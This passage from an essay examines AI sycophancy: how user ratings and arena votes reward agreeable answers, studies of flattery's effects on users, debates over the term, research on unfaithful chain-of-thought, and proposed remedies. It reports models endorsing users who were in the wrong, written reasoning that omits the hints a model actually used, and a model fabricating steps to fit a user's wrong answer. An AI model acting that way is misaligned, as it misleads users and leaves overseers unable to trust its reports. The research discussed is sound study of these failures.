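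OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less convincing. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably better evidence, because people have had time to discover some bad results, but they can still be satisfied with something that harmed them. The overfed customers of Thearion and Mithaecus, for example, went on praising their caterers after they fell ill.

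Thumbs data can be misleading at other companies too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting what they believed, valued or did. But users were rating whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply.

### Rankings by popular vote

Users' votes also affect which models get attention. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. A model that wins 60 per cent of its votes against another scores about 70 points higher on the site.

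In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had optimised for conversation reached second place on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. The publicly released version was later ranked around thirtieth. Voters may really have enjoyed the first version more, so their votes were not necessarily mistaken. But a developer choosing a model to write software would have learned little from its rank.

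The site's operators found that voters favour long answers with headings and lists, so in 2024 they began publishing rankings that adjust for length and layout. Adjusting for agreement with the user would be harder, because agreeing with a user who is right should count in a model's favour, and someone would first have to find out which users were right.

The votes are more informative when voters can check the answers. A visitor who runs two computer programs and votes for the one that works is judging by results, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually votes long before anyone knows how it ends.

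### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about such quarrels. They first measured how often eleven AI models endorsed users' actions. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in a dispute, the models still took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

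Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the guilty party in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other.

People who received endorsement felt more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes and 10 per cent in the real ones. When they wrote to the other person, half apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

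Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair. This closely fits Socrates' definition of flattery, because the replies pleased people with little regard for whether they had behaved well, and passed for impartial advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence, although they trusted the reply less than if they thought a person had written it.

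The evidence that endorsement harmed people is weaker. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had decided who was at fault, usually after hearing only one side. In the real disputes, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared endorsement only with criticism, omitting neutral replies because readers tended to take them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies that persuaded innocent people to apologise.

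More flattery does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave nearly 400 people one of four versions of the same model to discuss politics or improve an email. In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a different answer. The version instructed to put accuracy first answered correctly 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent, and the most flattering version 9 per cent.

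Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. When another AI model graded the final emails, their quality did not differ clearly between the groups. The accurate version had done better when users insisted on mistakes, and someone complaining about the wrong headphones may make few mistakes.

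People may also know they are choosing an assistant for company and not for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only people's choices would miss this distinction.

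Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, distinguished flattery from persuasion. They had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to twelve minutes. When the model was instructed to hold a position, people's opinions moved towards that position. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation, but the researchers found no link between sycophancy and whether people changed their minds. This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because nearly every conversation was sycophantic and there were few others to compare. The model also moved people towards feminism without instructions to take a side, so an assistant can influence users while seeming merely agreeable.

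### Whether a machine can flatter

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that "sycophancy" is the wrong word for this behavior, because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. They worry that the word makes people blame the model and overlook the developers who chose its rewards. They prefer "complacent", meaning that the model lets users' claims stand without question.

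Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, note that the studies they reviewed did not ask people whether the behaviour seemed sycophantic. They suggest using terms such as "agreeableness bias" when researchers have measured only agreement. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, keep the term "sycophancy" but define it without requiring intent, as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts or feels.

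The history of the word "sycophancy" doesn't help here, because in Athens a *sykophantēs* was someone who brought malicious prosecutions. The closest figure in the *Gorgias* is the cook who takes the doctor to court.

Germani and Spitale are right to direct attention to the developers. But "complacent" also suggests self-satisfaction, which is a state of mind, and it hardly describes a model that urges people to act on impulse. Du and colleagues define the behaviour by what it does, which avoids both problems.

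Socrates' word *kolakeia* (flattery) is also easier to apply to a machine than "sycophancy" is. It does not require a wish for gain. Aristotle's narrower definition does, so no language model is a flatterer by his standard, though a company that makes its model agreeable to sell subscriptions might be.

### Kindness without agreement

A test for sycophancy can mistake ordinary kindness for flattery. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined user who insists the earth is flat and says his peers have just humiliated him for it. A model that agrees with him to make him feel better is sycophantic. A model that lectures him on physics and ignores the humiliation is accurate but cold. A model could instead tell him that the earth is round and that it is sorry about what happened.

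Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score conversations on two scales, one for whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and one for whether it acknowledges what the user has said about himself. A model also fails on the first scale if it doesn't revise its judgement when the user gives good evidence, so it can't score well by never changing its answer. Over ten-turn conversations, the eight models they tested either gave in to users or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold. The researchers had favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so these failures are probably more common in the test than in ordinary use.

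Plutarch warned that people sometimes use harshness to prove that they aren't flatterers, and AI developers could make the same mistake. Harshness may also explain part of Naveed and Fain's result. Their participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its accuracy, although it had instructions to remain respectful.

Validation that seems to help is harder to judge. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects posts by ChatGPT users. Some said that constant validation had isolated people or confused them about what was real, while others credited it with improving someone's mental health. Both groups may be right about the people they describe. A person who despises herself may need to hear that her feelings make sense, but someone about to cut off his whole family may need to hear disagreement.

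### The standard that training sets

Training has a standard of success even if the language model has no motives, because training changes the model when its answers score badly. If the score depends only on which answer people like when they read it, that standard is pleasure, as it is for Socrates' cook, even if everyone at the company training the model cares about users' welfare.

Most developers use a mixed standard. OpenAI's rewards also reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, which are closer to a doctor's concerns. How much an assistant flatters people depends partly on the weight of each reward, and the GPT-4o update suggests that changing the weights can make a large difference. Human preferences can also meet the doctor's standard, as when a doctor compares two answers about chest pain and chooses the one more likely to save the patient.

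Naveed and Fain's four versions differed only in their instructions, so a model can have the means to answer correctly and still fail to do so. In this respect the flattering version is less like Socrates' cook than like the snack chemist, who knows a lot about nutrition but doesn't use it in her work. But to class the model with her, we would also need to know whether it can give an account.

### Whether a model's reasons are its own

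AI models can explain almost anything, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. But Gorgias could also speak fluently on any subject, so an explanation alone is weak evidence of expertise. We also need to know whether the explanation is correct and whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second point. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

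*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by another group at Anthropic, examined the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another test, a user asked about a difficult calculation and said he had got 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to find a middle step that would produce it, then presented the steps as if it had checked his answer.

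A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR gave models hints that took some work to use. The models had to do that work in their written reasoning, and they almost always revealed that they were using the hint. Newer models have since replaced the ones both groups tested, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between easy and hard hints.

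An explanation can also be correct without describing how anyone reached the conclusion. A doctor who prescribes a drug because a salesman bought her lunch may still explain correctly how the drug works. Her explanation meets much of Socrates' account condition, and another doctor could check it. But a patient who can't check it would want to know about the lunch. Similarly, a user who can't check a model's answer would want to know whether the model would have given the same answer to someone who hoped for the opposite. The user can easily test this by asking again in a new conversation without revealing which answer they want.

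### Proofs and advice

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid the problem of trust by stating a theorem in a formal language such as Lean and having a program check that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones. The result depends on whether the proof is correct, not on how appealing it is. If developers reward a model for proofs that pass, pleasing people does not increase its reward.

Shapira and his colleagues distinguish preference training from training with rewards based on a proof checker or software tests. If those rewards favour wrong answers, the developer has specified the task badly and can try to correct it. A preference-based reward that favours flattery, however, may accurately record what raters like.

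Even a proof checker needs human supervision, because it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Only someone who understands the mathematics can tell whether that statement means what the author intended. Software tests leave more room for error, since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tested.

Most advice can't be checked the way a proof can. A woman who asks whether to apologise to her sister may not know for years whether it was a good idea, and will never know what would have happened otherwise. She and her adviser may not agree on what a good result would be. Training can therefore make a model excellent at proofs while it still flatters people who ask about their quarrels. Someone who trusts its personal advice because it is good at mathematics makes the same mistake as Gorgias, who thought that persuading his brother's patients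 qualified an orator to be public physician.

### Remedies

One remedy is to have experts decide what a good answer contains. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might require an answer to advise someone with certain symptoms to go to hospital, even if they would rather not. The criteria draw on medical knowledge that most users lack. But the doctors judge the advice, not its results, so they can pass on any mistake their profession shares.

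The wording of such criteria also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write criteria for admirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Although nobody had asked for criteria that rewarded flattery, those for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then chose twenty such qualities that seemed likely to encourage agreement and trained a small model on each. On average, these models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite qualities. The effect was small, and qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

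Developers could also penalise agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward that would stop tuning from increasing sycophancy. A penalty for all agreement would also apply when the user was right, so developers would need a reliable way to identify users' mistakes. This is feasible for arithmetic but very difficult for questions about someone's marriage.

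When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all fourteen models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice. Still, they are a reason for developers to leave the profile out when someone asks a factual question.

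In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested delayed feedback by simulating a shopping assistant and letting raters see the consequences of a purchase before they judged the advice. Training on immediate ratings had encouraged the assistant to mislead customers about whether a product had the features they wanted, while training on the delayed ratings produced more useful advice. Delayed feedback works well when a television lacks a feature, because the customer discovers the problem as soon as he looks for the feature. It would not help a student who never takes the later course that would reveal the problem, or a patient who recovers and wrongly credits the treatment.

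Scoring by outcomes replaces the user's opinion with a measure of what happened. A company could randomly give two versions of an assistant to different pupils and compare their marks in an exam taken without AI, as researchers did with the maths tutors in Turkey. Such a trial would be much better evidence of benefit than any number of thumbs-up ratings. But it gives one score to a whole version after weeks or months, whereas training needs a score for each of many answers. It might work best as a check before launch, with faster rewards used for training.

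The company would also have to choose the right outcome. Doctors once judged heart drugs by whether they steadied the heartbeat, and patients who took the drugs died more often. Exam marks are a reasonable choice for a maths tutor, though Carrell and West's study of calculus teachers shows that even marks can mislead. When a woman asks whether to leave her husband, it is hard to think of any outcome that the company could measure and should reward. Asking her a year later whether she was glad she took the advice would produce another satisfaction score.
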